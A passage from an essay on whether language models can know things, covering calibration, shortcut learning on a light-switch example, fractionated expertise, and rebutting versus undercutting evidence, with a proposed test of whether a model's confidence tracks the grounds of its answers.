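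The features for familiar names fit the first ability better than the second. They respond to the name in the input and don't seem to depend on how the model would retrieve a fact about it.

Training meets the condition about practice better than almost any human career does. The light-switch networks got an exact answer for every training string, and a language model gets feedback on every token it predicts. Whether the environment is regular in the right way depends on the data. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term *wicked environment* for one in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is a doctor who often predicted correctly that patients were about to develop typhoid, because he infected them himself by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. The file with a blank after every "on" string is wicked in this sense, since training on it rewards a network for relying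 on the blank. A network whose weights stay fixed after training also gets no further training when the environment changes.

A model's confidence also needs feedback, and its token probabilities get more than its written statements of confidence. Next-token training gives the smallest average penalty when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, which would help to explain why token probabilities are often well calibrated before later training distorts them. But a model that writes "I'm 90% sure" has learned the phrase largely from people describing their own certainty. Ordinary training on text never checks whether the model is right 90% of the time when it writes this. Methods like *CALIBER* add that check, but only for the questions used in training.

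Even ideal feedback leaves a model weak in situations that rarely come up in training. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, yet KataGo often estimated a very high chance of winning when it was about to lose a ring of stones. Kahneman and Klein call a similar pattern in people *fractionated expertise*. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and it is hard for anyone, including the auditor, to tell where the skill ends.

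### Evidence against an answer and evidence against its grounds

If a model's confidence fell whenever its shortcut was about to fail or a user gave it good evidence against its answer, it would have much of what access internalists want. Unlike Truetemp with his hidden thermometer, it would have a basis for setting how firmly it holds an answer, and it would come close to Sosa's reflective knowledge.

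Models have some of this responsiveness. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to estimate the probability that the model knew the answer to a question. They trained it on trivia questions without supporting documents, but its estimate also rose when they added a relevant document to the prompt.

BonJour could reply that such confidence is only another hunch and needs its own reason. But that requirement leads to Bergmann's endless series, so it would count against human knowledge too.

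A better objection is that a model with no information about which method it used can't respond correctly, except by luck, to evidence about its grounds. Philosophers distinguish *rebutting* evidence, which suggests that a belief is false, from *undercutting* evidence, which suggests only that its grounds don't support it. Suppose a language model has labelled a file of light-switch strings, and the user then mentions that the blanks at the ends of the lines were a typing accident. This doesn't suggest that any particular answer is wrong, but if the model relied on the blanks, it should now lose nearly all confidence in its answers, whereas it should keep its confidence if it counted the presses. An alarm for unusual inputs wouldn't help, because strings with blanks look exactly as they did before.

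Someone could perhaps train a model to lower its confidence only in answers that had depended on the blanks. But information about the grounds for its answers would then be controlling its confidence, which is a form of access to those grounds even if the model couldn't put them into words. This suggests that responsiveness to evidence can substitute for the ability to state reasons, but that a system can't respond to every kind of evidence without some access to what its answers rest on.

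Calibration scores don't test whether a model can tell when its shortcut is failing. To test this, a researcher could give a model some questions that it answers using a known cue and others that it works out properly, and use patching to confirm which are which. She could then tell the model that the cue is worthless and see whether its confidence falls only on the questions where it used the cue.
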